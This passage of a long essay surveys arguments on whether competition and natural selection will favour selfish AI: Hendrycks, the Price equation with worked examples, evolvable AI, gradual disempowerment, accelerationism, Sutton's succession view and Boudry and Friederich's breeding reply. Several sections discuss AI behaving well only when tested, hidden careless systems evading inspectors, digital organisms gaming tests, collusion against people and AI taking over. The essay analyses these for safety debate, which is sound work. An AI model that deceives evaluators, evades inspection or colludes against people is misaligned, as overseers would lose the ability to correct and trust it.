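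A definition this broad makes the second premise easier to defend, because it covers both software that replaces three payroll clerks and software that seizes a power grid. Hendrycks says that selfishness needn't involve seeking power, preserving oneself or colluding with others, because each of these can sometimes reduce the number of copies. The catastrophic conclusion therefore also requires that deception and power-seeking would give AI systems an advantage in the market they actually face. In support of this, he argues that a system that only appears useful can sell as well as one that is useful, and that people will hesitate to shut down a system their daily work depends on. These mechanisms are plausible, but he doesn't measure how strong they are.

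### The Price equation

To show that selection isn't confined to biology, Hendrycks appeals to an equation that George Price published in 1970. It contains no genes, and it applies to anything whose copies can vary:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the value of the trait being studied in each system. Suppose z is 1 for a careless system, which skips safety checks, and 0 for a careful one. The average, z̄, is then the share of systems that are careless, and Δz̄ is the change in that share over one cycle of copying. A system's fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves in the next cycle, counting itself if it survives, and w̄ is the average fitness.

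The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures selection, the extent to which systems with the trait leave more copies than systems without it. The last term, E(w Δz), is the average difference in the trait between copies and their originals, weighted by the number of copies. It includes any change to the trait during copying, such as changes caused by errors or retraining.

In a simple example, 10 of 100 systems are careless and 90 are careful. In each cycle the number of careless ones grows by a factor of 1.2, because skipping checks makes them cheaper, while the number of careful ones stays the same. After one cycle, 12 of 102 systems are careless, or 11.8 per cent. The equation gives the same result. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018, and the last term is zero because the copies are exact. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.02 gives a rise of about 1.8 percentage points in the careless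 share.

The ratio of careless to careful systems starts at 1 to 9 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each cycle. Over 12 cycles it grows by a factor of about 8.9, so careless systems make up about half the population after 12 cycles and roughly 90 per cent after 24.

People can stop this spread by withdrawing or retraining careless systems. Withdrawing one sixth of them each cycle lowers their growth factor from 1.2 to 1.2 × 5/6 = 1, so their share stays at 10 per cent. Retraining changes the last term of the equation instead. At the starting share, turning 15 per cent of the careless copies into careful ones would cancel the effect of selection.

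The Price equation is a mathematical identity that holds for every population, including one in which careful systems win. If customers avoided careless systems, the covariance would be negative and the careless share would shrink. The equation supports Hendrycks's claim that selection can act on AI, but it can't show that selection will favour selfish AI.

The speed also depends on the size of the advantage and the length of each cycle. With an advantage of 2 per cent per cycle instead of 20, the careless systems would need about 111 cycles to reach half. That would take more than 55 years if a cycle is a new model every six months, which leaves a lot of time to react, but less than five days if agents copied and altered themselves every hour. Hendrycks says the conditions for selection are so easily met that only its intensity is in doubt, but almost everything about the danger depends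 on that intensity. He says it will be high if AI systems adapt quickly, vary widely and face hard competition.

### Why altruism might not extend to people

Natural selection also produced a good deal of kindness. Vampire bats feed blood to group members that have found none, and people often help strangers. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain such behaviour and argues that most would not work between humans and AI, or would lead AI systems to favour one another.

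Reciprocity works when the helper can expect something in return. Suppose helping someone takes 1 unit of effort and brings back 5 if they return the favour. Helping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of that is above 20 per cent. If the other party can offer only half a unit, helping isn't worthwhile even if they are certain to return the favour. Hendrycks thinks people will have too little to offer once AI systems can do everything better than people can. A good reputation among people would also be worth little to systems that no longer need them. Current AI systems depend on people for chips and electricity, so this argument applies to a later stage, and how people use their bargaining power before then could matter a great deal.

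Kin selection explains why animals make sacrifices for relatives. Under the biologist William Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping when relatedness multiplied by the benefit to the relative is greater than the loss to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so the benefit must be more than twice the loss. Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version, because if humans and AI are hardly related, almost no benefit is large enough for selection to favour helping.

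His own definition weakens this step because it counts information instead of genes. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so by that definition they carry more human information than any other species does. But a model could spread that information without keeping any people alive, so the relationship would not necessarily protect people.

Groups of cooperators can also beat groups of selfish individuals, so selection may favour traits that are good for the group. But this helps people only if groups that include them do better than groups made up entirely of AIs. Cooperation within a group may also not extend to outsiders, as with chimpanzees, which help members of their own troop but attack other troops without mercy.

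Finally, a very intelligent system might work out that harming people is wrong. Hendrycks points out that relying on this for safety assumes that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that the system will act on them. He particularly doubts that the truths would be good for humans. A system convinced that it should maximise total pleasure might decide to replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy.

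### What Hendrycks would do about it

Some of Hendrycks's countermeasures change the AI systems. Developers can reward better behaviour in training, and they could have a system simulate a parliament whose delegates represent different moral theories, so that no single theory decides everything. But rewards apply only to behaviour that people observe. Volkswagen fitted its cars with software that cut emissions during official tests, and a capable AI might likewise behave well only when tested. Hendrycks therefore wants tools for inspecting a model's internals, and an "artificial conscience", a separate module that blocks unacceptable actions before the system takes them.

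Other measures deal with many systems at once. Cooperative AI agents could join forces against any that try to seize power, much as early human groups restrained would-be tyrants. Hendrycks calls this an AI Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes. It would fail if one system became stronger than the rest combined, and would be disastrous if the members colluded against people. He also wants AI to be regulated the way aircraft are.

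He considers all of these imperfect and hopes that several together will cover one another's gaps. In his conclusion, he recommends funding safety research, giving AI systems no rights for the next several decades, and having companies and states cooperate on an unprecedented scale to remove the competitive pressure. He opposes early rights because they would limit people's ability to decide which systems get copied. Cooperation could achieve the most because it could remove the advantage that careless systems have, while the other measures try to resist it.

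### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen didn't see why Hendrycks found his own argument so forceful. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen noted that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent without a formal model to support it. He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of such models, and asked why Hendrycks wouldn't build one when the future of the world is at stake.

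Cowen wanted any such model to include two things. First, people copy and recommend the systems that please them, at least early on. Few people want to hire a ruthless assistant, so selection might favour pleasant ones. Second, people can offer AI the kind of contract that employers use to motivate staff whose work they can't fully observe. Under many conditions such contracts get a fair amount of work done, and if a system shirked altogether, people would stop investing in it. Cowen also complained that Hendrycks relied on odd anecdotes, such as one about a dog in Paris that supposedly pushed children into the Seine to earn steaks for rescuing them.

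The complaint about rigour is fair, because a claim that one trait will beat another is a claim about growth rates, and Hendrycks gives none. But his paper includes a partial answer to the point about pleasing people. A system that people reward for pleasing them may learn to tell them what they want to hear, and the less they know about a subject, the less able they are to notice. Contracts have a similar weakness, because they tie pay to a result the employer can check.

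In October 2023 Marginal Revolution posted the abstract of a paper presenting a formal model by the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balazs Szentes. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes 2024) studies firms that care only about profit and use AI to automate production, including the production of more AI. Because of this feedback, machines programmed to distort production in favour of machines can enter the market and displace those that produce efficiently. Whether the market keeps them out depends crucially on transparency. The model supports Hendrycks's worry about competition and makes it more specific by identifying transparency as something people could try to improve. Lo and Zhao have since modelled how humans and AI might evolve together.

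### Breeders and ecosystems

Hendrycks sees little use in separating natural from artificial selection, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry centre their argument on a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in April 2026. The breeder and ecosystem scenarios come from their paper, and they expect human control to erode in the ecosystem scenario.

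Müller and colleagues call AI evolvable if its parts, its learning rules and the conditions of its deployment can undergo Darwinian evolution. This requires replication, heredity, variation and selection, but what evolves needn't be a model's weights. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes an experiment that evolved prompts, the written instructions a model receives, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Müller and colleagues see other steps toward evolvable AI, such as agents that reward and deploy themselves and AI that writes code for robots.

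People who hold this view say that in ecosystems selfish copying reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. A famous case is Tierra, a computer world that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. He started it with a program of 80 instructions that only copied itself, with occasional errors. Parasites that Ray had not written soon appeared. They were programs about half as long that had lost the copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. Tierra shows that cheating doesn't require intelligence. But its programs had nothing to do except reproduce, whereas people keep today's AI systems running because the systems do useful work.

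Evolution in AI could also be much faster than in organisms. An animal's genes don't carry what it learns to its offspring, but an AI system could pass on what it had acquired. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, where Szathmáry works, such systems could also improve by design, without waiting for useful mutations. Bacteria sometimes gain resistance to antibiotics by taking genes from other lineages, and Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains how a language model might do something similar by predicting which function it needs and then finding the code for it. These mechanisms would also speed up breeding, in which people control the copying, so speed is most dangerous where people have lost that control.

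Imperfect control may even make escape more likely, because it leaves behind the systems it fails to detect. In the earlier example, people withdrew one sixth of the careless systems each cycle and the spread stopped. Suppose one careless system in a hundred can hide its carelessness from inspectors. These hidden systems start as one in a thousand of the whole population, but they keep growing by a factor of 1.2 each cycle while the number of other systems stays constant. After about 38 cycles they make up half the population. Inspections have delayed the spread by 26 cycles, but by then nearly all the remaining careless systems are ones that inspectors can't detect.

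Something like this happened in an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria. He wanted to stop his digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant in isolation and removed any that outpaced its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to climb again. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then made the test more like the ordinary environment, which helped but did not solve the problem.

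Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control, which "needs to be absolute and complete", the HUN-REN Centre reports. They would restrict replication, treat variants of a model as genetic material, and change the selection pressures so that deception is no longer an advantage. They demand complete control because, if a single leak can grow until it dominates, partial control would only delay this. But absolute control may be impossible, since companies already publish the weights of some models and nobody can recall downloaded copies. It would also give enormous power to whoever held it.

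The danger they describe doesn't depend on AGI. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* explains that AI systems and people already use the same energy and computing power, and that a system that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert resources people need to survive. Szathmáry warns of a new "major transition" in evolution, comparable to the step from single cells to animals, in which AI replaces people or at least dominates them.

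Researchers disagree about how close this is. The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in the same journal that current AI is domesticated. *The Selfish Machine* doubts that even ruthless markets would favour selfish traits as long as intelligent planners guide the selection. It agrees, however, that AI reproducing without supervision could be a grave danger. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the two scenarios useful but point out that regulators would need a measurable way to tell when a system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

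### When institutions no longer need people

Selection also acts on the organisations that use AI. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI. The economy, the state and culture serve people reasonably well at present partly because they can't run without people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to pass them on.

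AI could weaken each of these ties. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper machines can undersell one that doesn't. The Price equation can describe this competition, where z is the share of a firm's decisions that AI makes and w is the firm's growth. If firms that rely more on AI grow faster, the average share of decisions made by AI rises even if no manager changes policy, and it rises further when slower firms copy faster ones. A state that taxes machines has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy or educated, which is similar to Keller's fear about governments that depend on oil revenue. If AI systems write and read most of what circulates, ideas can spread even when they don't benefit people.

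The changes could also reinforce one another. For instance, firms that no longer employed many people might lobby governments that no longer depended on workers' taxes. In this account, trouble could arise even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, whereas Hendrycks expects it to come from selfish AI agents.

An objection to this is that if AI systems really served their users, people could ask them to warn of the loss and help prevent it. One reply draws on Hendrycks's argument about groups of agents. Each fisherman may know that the fish stock will collapse and still gain by fishing today, and honest advice doesn't change that. Likewise, a firm whose AI warned it about the long-term effects of automation would still lose customers if it alone held back from automating. The objection keeps some force, however, because AI might help people negotiate and enforce an agreement.

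Another objection is that people would still own the firms and elect the governments. They could live on dividends, as Barnett expects, and vote for policies that protect them. But property and votes are only as secure as the institutions that enforce them, and those institutions would need people less. The disagreement is partly about whether laws can outlast the conditions that produced them. They sometimes do. Retired people, for example, can no longer strike but can still vote to keep their pensions.

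*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose power. Progress could be interrupted if mass unemployment brought to power governments that restrict AI, or if a financial crash cut off the money for new data centres. An interruption might give people a chance to regain power, but it would not restore that power by itself, because a firm that had dismissed its staff would have little reason to hire them back. Kulveit and colleagues think people can avoid this loss of power with better data, regulation and international coordination, though they expect this to take substantial effort.

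## The view that competition should be left to run

Hendrycks and Kulveit expect competition to end human control over the future, and both want to prevent this. Other writers expect something similar and welcome it, or think that stopping it would be worse. Some value what competition produces, even if humans disappear. Others think competition is better for people, because they trust rivals to restrain one another more than they trust anyone to be in charge.

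### Land on selection and intelligence

Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, later became a leading writer in neoreaction, a movement hostile to democracy and equality. In his blog essay *Hell-Baked*, he accepts the label "Social Darwinist". He argues that nature produced complex creatures and human intelligence only by killing off most variants over immense periods, and concludes that "everything of value has been built in Hell". He adds that whatever escapes selection decays, so mercy slowly undoes what selection produced.

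The claim about origins does not show that the process should continue. Anatomists once learnt from the bodies of hanged criminals, but surgery no longer depends on hangings. The claim about decay would give a reason to keep selection going, but it has some support only in biology and doesn't apply to AI models. Fish that moved into dark caves lost their eyes over many generations. A computer can copy a model's weights exactly and check the copy for errors, so a model without rivals doesn't get worse.

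Land's other main argument is against the orthogonality thesis, named by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which says that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If the thesis is right, a brilliant machine could devote itself to making paperclips. *Against Orthogonality* starts from a claim that Land's opponents accept, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that nearly any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself, gather resources and use them efficiently. Most people treat these drives as means to some further end, but Land thinks there is no further end, and writes that "Omohundro drives exhaust the domain of real purposes". In his view, nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating useful ones, as when parents love their children because that love once kept children alive.

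In *Of Machines and Monkeys*, the blogger Malcolm Pollack finds this account of where values come from plausible if nature is all there is. He points out that people are then free to choose their goals, and he chooses human ones, which Land calls "monkey business". Human history also counts against Land, because people use contraception and adopt children. Values that began as aids to reproduction can therefore outlast that function and even work against it.

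Land also predicts that a mind devoted to improving its own intelligence will beat one that serves a fixed goal. However, a mind whose fixed goal is to make paperclips also has a reason to become more intelligent, since that would let it make more of them. The two might behave almost identically while they competed. The paperclip maker's one disadvantage would be having to check before each upgrade that its goal would survive. Land's prediction depends on how much that checking would slow it down, which nobody knows.

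In *Will-to-Think*, Land moves from predicting what will win to arguing about what people should want. In a familiar thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. Land imagines a pill that would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land argues that refusing this pill means trusting something more than intelligence, and that nobody can defend the refusal by reasoning without relying on the intelligence they distrust.

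Gandhi has more than two options, though. He could look for a milder pill, or first work out which of his values he would mind losing. Either would use intelligence, not reject it. The comparison with AGI is also loose, because Gandhi himself would become more intelligent, whereas with AGI the machines would gain the intelligence and everyone else would bear the risk.

### Effective accelerationism

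Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022 and wants AI development to go as fast as possible. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who wrote under the name Beff Jezos. The movement's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) appeals to thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, and in particular to a result about how likely a process is to run backwards:

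P(forward) / P(backward) = e^σ

Here σ is the entropy the process produces, in units of Boltzmann's constant. Entropy roughly measures how far energy has spread out. If σ is 5, the process is about 148 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. The physicist Jeremy England drew on this result to suggest that matter with a steady supply of energy tends to settle into arrangements that use a lot of it, because such changes are hard to undo. The founders of e/acc extend the idea to civilisations. They think the universe favours those that capture more energy, and that people should help this process.

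No one has shown that England's idea holds for civilisations, and even if it does, that would not make them good. A forest fire also uses up energy quickly, and σ doesn't measure whether anyone's life is worth living. The physics also gives no reason to hurry, since a civilisation that grew carefully for a million years would capture far more energy than one that grew fast and destroyed itself.

The movement's appeal to markets is easier to defend. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev take *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, as representative of accelerationism. Andreessen calls markets "a discovery machine" and says that everything good comes from growth. He thinks more technology can solve any material problem. Oldenburg and Papyshev object that he treats market success as moral legitimacy and dismisses critics as Luddites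 or communists. Andreessen also has a financial interest, since his firm invests in AI companies.

Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from Land, but the two want the machine for incompatible reasons. Andreessen says that it serves people. Land thinks capitalism has its own ends and gives people what they want only as a step towards them. If Land is right, Andreessen loses his reason for speeding things up, and Mechanize's founders, who expect automation to bring abundance, lose theirs.

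### AI as humanity's offspring

Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on reinforcement learning. In September 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI or technologically enhanced humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. His argument has four steps:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
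2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four. The first is true, but it proves less than Sutton needs. Countries that agreed on little else were able to phase out CFCs because they only had to agree about one group of gases. The fourth fits relations between humans and chimpanzees better than relations among humans, since the most intelligent people seldom rule. It would probably hold if the gap between AI and people became large enough and AI systems were free to pursue their own goals. A system that reliably did what people asked might be very intelligent without holding any power itself.

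Sutton says that succession could turn out well or badly, but he encourages people to feel positive about it. In his view, plants and animals make copies of themselves without understanding how they work, whereas people design AI, and AI will design more AI. He considers this shift from copying to design the fourth great stage of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. He says it is "our choice" whether to see AI systems as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to fear.

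Patel replied that kinship is not enough. The Nazis were human, and anyone who knew that the next generation would be Nazis would worry about handing it power. He also compared AI to the Russian Revolution, where someone unhappy under the tsar had good reason to ask what kind of change was coming before supporting it. Patel suggested treating AI as good parents treat a child, teaching it to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but not planning its career.

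Sutton answered that most people have never had much influence over governments or nuclear weapons, and that he considers the present state of the world "pretty bad". He warned humans against feeling entitled to the future just because they were here first. He also said that change should be voluntary. This condition is hard to combine with his forecast that succession is inevitable, because people can't refuse something inevitable.

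Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, also thinks of AI systems as descendants. In essays such as *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argues that much of the fear of AI is really fear of the future. People in the Middle Ages would have been appalled by many of today's values. If human history continues long enough, distant descendants would seem just as strange to people alive now, even if no one builds AGI. He thinks someone who accepts that kind of change should not object to descendants merely because they are artificial.

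This is a good reply to people who would accept any human future but no artificial one. It is weaker against people who would also resist a cruel human future. Speed matters too, because values have usually changed over generations, with parents and children living side by side, whereas AGI might displace people alive today. Nobody knows whether AI systems would be conscious, as human descendants almost certainly would be.

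Hanson has a more practical reason for accepting descendants with different values. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he points out that people live safely beside neighbours whose values they don't share, because the same law protects both. AI systems would need property law to deal with one another, and robbing humans would weaken it. This is open to doubt, because American settlers took land from Native Americans while respecting one another's property, and their own titles remained secure.

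### Planners, power and rival AI systems

Sutton's main political advice is to avoid central control. In a talk in Edmonton in May 2025, he listed calls to pause AI, align it with people's goals and limit its computing power. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he found the arguments for these measures "eerily similar" to arguments for controlling people, for instance by restricting speech or imposing tariffs. He wants "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines with different goals work together for mutual benefit. In *The future of AI*, a talk in Los Angeles the following February, Sutton (2026) gave the same advice and called AI the inevitable next step in the universe's development.

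His list combines things that each developer can do alone, such as aligning an assistant with its user's goals, with things like a global limit on computing power, which would need some central authority or at least a treaty. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, Sutton calls cooperation "the source of all that is good in the world". A slowdown negotiated by several governments would be cooperation between parties with different goals, so by this standard he ought to find it more acceptable than he does, though he admits that people are often bad at cooperating.

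The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a better reason to distrust central control. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns local and passing circumstances. Suppose a mine closes and tin becomes scarce. The price rises, and people all over the world use less tin without needing to know why. A planner would have to find out who could most easily manage without tin, and by then the facts would have changed.

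On this view, no government or committee can know in advance which AGI designs are best or what people will want from them. Companies that try many approaches will find out sooner, while a regulator that picks one may choose badly. The history of AI supports this to some extent, since for years most researchers thought neural networks, the basis of today's models, were a dead end.

The argument depends on prices including the harm a product does. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $50 billion by skipping a safety test, but skipping it creates a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would destroy the company and do $100 trillion of damage to everyone else. The company's expected loss is only $10 billion, so skipping the test pays. The expected loss to everyone else is $1 trillion, or 20 times what the company gains. Hayek accepted this limit in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944),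 where he wrote that prices can't deal with factory smoke or deforestation, because much of the harm falls on people who have no part in the sale. Markets also rely on people learning from failures, which is possible only if some people survive them.

Another argument against central control is that it concentrates power. An organization that could stop everyone else from building AGI could probably build it and use it against them. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing would leave the most powerful models with a few companies and governments and shut out the people who might defend against misuse. This is a serious problem for proposals such as Müller and colleagues' demand for complete control over the copying of AI. But competition could also leave one party in charge, if the first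 company to build AGI gained a lead that others could never close.

In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* (2023), an essay for Wired, the science-fiction writer David Brin argues that societies have controlled powerful people by setting them against one another, through rival firms, political parties, courts and newspapers, and never by making them good. He wants AI systems to check one another in the same way, just as someone attacked by a very clever lawyer hires another lawyer.

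For this to work, people have to know which AI system did what. Brin would give each system a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware, which he calls a "soul kernel". People and other AI systems could refuse to deal with anything unregistered, and a system that exposed another's misconduct would earn a reward, such as more computing power. Like Hendrycks's AI Leviathan, the plan could fail if the systems colluded or one outgrew the rest. People might also struggle to judge the accusations if two systems blamed each other in terms nobody could follow.

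Brin therefore wants competition with rules. Somebody has to keep the register, check the hardware and give out the rewards. He often compares good competition to sport, which needs referees. Setting those rules would be a way of steering AI, even though no one would choose the winner.

### What competition could destroy

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how competition could remove what makes life worth living while technology kept improving. In one scenario, an upload, a human mind running on a computer, might replace its arithmetic with a faster module bought from elsewhere, then its planning, then its memory. Uploads that refused to do this would get less work done than their rivals and fall behind. If consciousness depends on how the original parts of a mind fit together, it could vanish without anyone choosing to give it up.

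The other scenario is about enjoyment. Humour, music, dance and sport may have evolved partly as displays, because only a healthy and clever person can do them well. Future minds could prove their abilities more easily, for instance by letting an employer inspect their records. Displays would then no longer be worth the effort, and minds that did nothing but work would outcompete the rest. Even a small advantage would eventually be enough, as in the earlier example of careless and careful AI systems.

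The notes on e/acc deny that the first of these dangers is real, claiming that intelligent systems without consciousness would be at a disadvantage and that competition would eliminate them. This would be true if consciousness did something useful that nothing else could do as efficiently. No one knows whether it does, and the notes give no evidence. Bostrom uses his scenarios to challenge the assumption that evolution tends towards things people value. They only need to be possible for that purpose, and he doesn't claim that they are likely.

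Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, made a broader version of the argument in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He used the name Moloch, from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, for situations in which rivals sacrifice something they all value because anyone who keeps it loses. In one of his examples, a lake has 1,000 fish farms that could each earn $1,000 a month, but the waste from each farm costs every farm $1 a month, so none of them earns anything. If every farm runs a filter that solves the problem for $300 a month, each earns $700.

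One owner then switches his filter off. He earns $999, and the others earn $699. More owners copy him, since each saves $300 by polluting and loses only $1 from his own waste. Once 400 have switched off, the polluters earn $600 each, less than when everyone ran a filter, and those who still filter earn $300. Each of those still filtering would earn more by switching off, so eventually they all do, and all the farms earn nothing again.

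Alexander thinks four things have kept such contests from destroying everything people value. Resources are sometimes plentiful, so nobody has to give up everything to survive. Human bodies have limits, so even a slave owner has to let his slaves sleep. Firms and politicians have to please customers and voters. People can also sometimes coordinate. He expects technology to weaken the first three. A machine doesn't sleep, for example, and a firm run by machines may not need human customers.

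Alexander largely accepts Land's account of where competition leads but disagrees that anyone should serve it. He hopes that people can build a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to end such contests. Bostrom similarly thinks that only a singleton, a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. He says a singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. Both proposals face the objection about concentrated power, since a singleton with bad values would have no rivals to correct it.

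People can avoid a free-for-all without submitting to a single ruler. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed shared resources themselves. In Alanya, in Turkey, about 100 fishers who used to fight over the best spots agreed to draw lots for them and then move along by one spot each day. They didn't need inspectors, because anyone who arrived at a good spot and found a cheat there would object. This is decentralised cooperation of the kind Sutton wants, but it rests on a rule that limits competition. Such a system would be harder to copy for AI, because a company can cheat inside its own data centre without anyone noticing.

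### How much control is justified

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the risks of AI seriously but is uneasy about some of the thinking behind the response to them. In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), he describes an attitude he calls "deep atheism". People with this attitude don't trust nature or intelligence to produce good outcomes on its own, and they want people with the right values to control the future.

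Carlsmith asks where such distrust ends. If a powerful AI would ruin the future by pursuing slightly wrong values to the limit, then other people's values might ruin it too, since no two people agree about everything. Anyone who applied this argument consistently would want control for themselves. He thinks people who fear AI can therefore end up doing what they fear it will do, grabbing power before anyone else can.

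Carlsmith does not conclude that people should give up trying to shape the future. He replies to Hanson that fear of AI is not only prejudice against strangers, since people who would happily share the world with very different minds can still object to being killed or robbed by them. He draws on the liberal tradition, in which people with conflicting values respect one another's boundaries and settle their differences by fair means. By this standard, people may defend themselves against an AI that tries to seize power, and they may influence the future through argument, example and law. But they should be much more reluctant to decide every later generation's values, and they should consider what they owe to AI systems that might be conscious.

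Respecting boundaries answers Sutton's complaint about entitlement better than it answers the question of what to put into an AI in the first place. Boundaries protect minds that already exist, and before training there is no mind whose values a developer could respect. Training will produce some habits whatever the developer does. The AI is no freer if competition shapes those habits according to what sells than if the developer chooses them deliberately, though either may be the better way to form a mind.

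### If competition is inevitable but bad

If competition will decide the outcome, as Sutton forecasts, but that outcome is as bleak as Bostrom's scenarios, the case for acceleration fails, because hurrying would only bring the bad outcome sooner. Land's forecast about which minds win would be unaffected, but anyone who cares about consciousness or enjoyment would have no reason to welcome their victory. The pride that Sutton encourages people to take in their successors would also be unjustified, because it too depends on competition producing something good.

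If people can't prevent powerful AI systems from competing, Brin's and Hanson's practical proposals would become more important. People would have good reason to want those systems to report one another's crimes and to depend on laws that also protect humans. Both proposals assume that people can still influence the rules of competition, but neither requires anyone to think that competition is good.

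The arguments about planners' knowledge and concentrated power don't depend on competition being inevitable. They can succeed even if competition turns out fairly badly, as long as central control would turn out worse. They matter most if people can choose between the two. They are weakest when the danger is extinction, because extinction is permanent, while people may eventually overthrow a bad world government unless AI has made it impossible to remove.

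## The view that people can breed AI systems as they bred animals

Dog breeders compete, and they have mostly produced dogs that don't bite their owners. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think AI development could turn out similarly. In *The Selfish Machine*, their reply to Hendrycks in the journal Philosophical Studies, they accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection and that the companies selling them compete fiercely. But they reject the conclusion that this will produce selfish AI, because people choose which systems to copy, and most people want systems that do as they ask.

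Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. To show that AI systems evolve, he needs only Lewontin's conditions, which breeding also meets. But to predict that they will be selfish, he relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals reproduce. Boudry and Friederich agree with him that a population can evolve whether or not someone is choosing, but they think this makes a large difference to what the population becomes. Wolves and poodles, for example, both evolved under Lewontin's conditions, but only poodles were bred by people.

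Their argument covers only selection. They set aside Omohundro's argument about self-preservation, which would apply even to a system that had never competed with anything. Someone could therefore agree with them about breeding and still expect powerful AI to be dangerous.

### How closely AI development resembles natural selection

Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology. In 2009 he argued that natural selection comes in degrees, and he placed populations in a "Darwinian space" with a scale for each feature of how they reproduce. One scale is how accurately offspring copy their parents. Another is whether special cells, such as eggs and sperm, do the reproducing. Godfrey-Smith also asks whether small changes to an organism usually make small changes to its success, and how much success depends on the organism's own features instead of luck.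 Slime moulds are a marginal case because they have no clear divide between generations, and empires are another because they grow and shrink without clearly producing offspring.

AI development departs from the textbook case in several ways.

| Feature | Textbook natural selection | AI development, as Boudry and Friederich see it |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Unclear, but engineers plan many of the changes |
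| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including rivals' products |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Sometimes large, with whole parts designed afresh |
| What decides who reproduces | Survival and mating, with nobody choosing | Deliberate choices by developers, customers and regulators |

The first three rows have little bearing on whether AI will be selfish. Large changes might stop a selfish trait from building up gradually, but they could also introduce one all at once. Boudry and Friederich rely most on the last row. They argue that even if every change to a model were random, intelligent selectors would still determine which changes lasted.

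### Who controls reproduction

Biologists most often call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, which is a matter of degree. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, because most roam freely and choose their own mates. People have much more control over how AI models reproduce. As Boudry and Friederich point out, GPT-5 exists because people at OpenAI decided to build and release it, not because GPT-4 competed in the wild and made slightly different copies of itself.

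When people control which animals breed, they can select against selfishness. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* explains that if a dog attacks a human, its owners usually put it down or at least don't let it breed. Over many generations this has favoured meek and obedient dogs.

One could still call such dogs selfish in Hendrycks's sense, which can cover anything that helps an animal's information spread. The genes of cocker spaniels have spread because people find floppy ears and soft fur irresistible, so one could say the genes manipulate breeders into copying them. Boudry and Friederich find this description misleading when a person does the choosing, because the person's tastes already explain the result. Defining selfishness this broadly also makes Hendrycks's conclusion less frightening, because a world full of AI systems that are selfish only in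 the way spaniels are would be fairly pleasant.

### The Siberian foxes

The best-known experiment on domestication began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, Siberia. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev wanted to know whether choosing animals for tameness alone would also produce other traits common in domestic animals, such as floppy ears and patchy coats. He expected it would, because he thought breeding for tameness would alter an animal's hormones and so its development, as his colleague Lyudmila Trut explains in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999).

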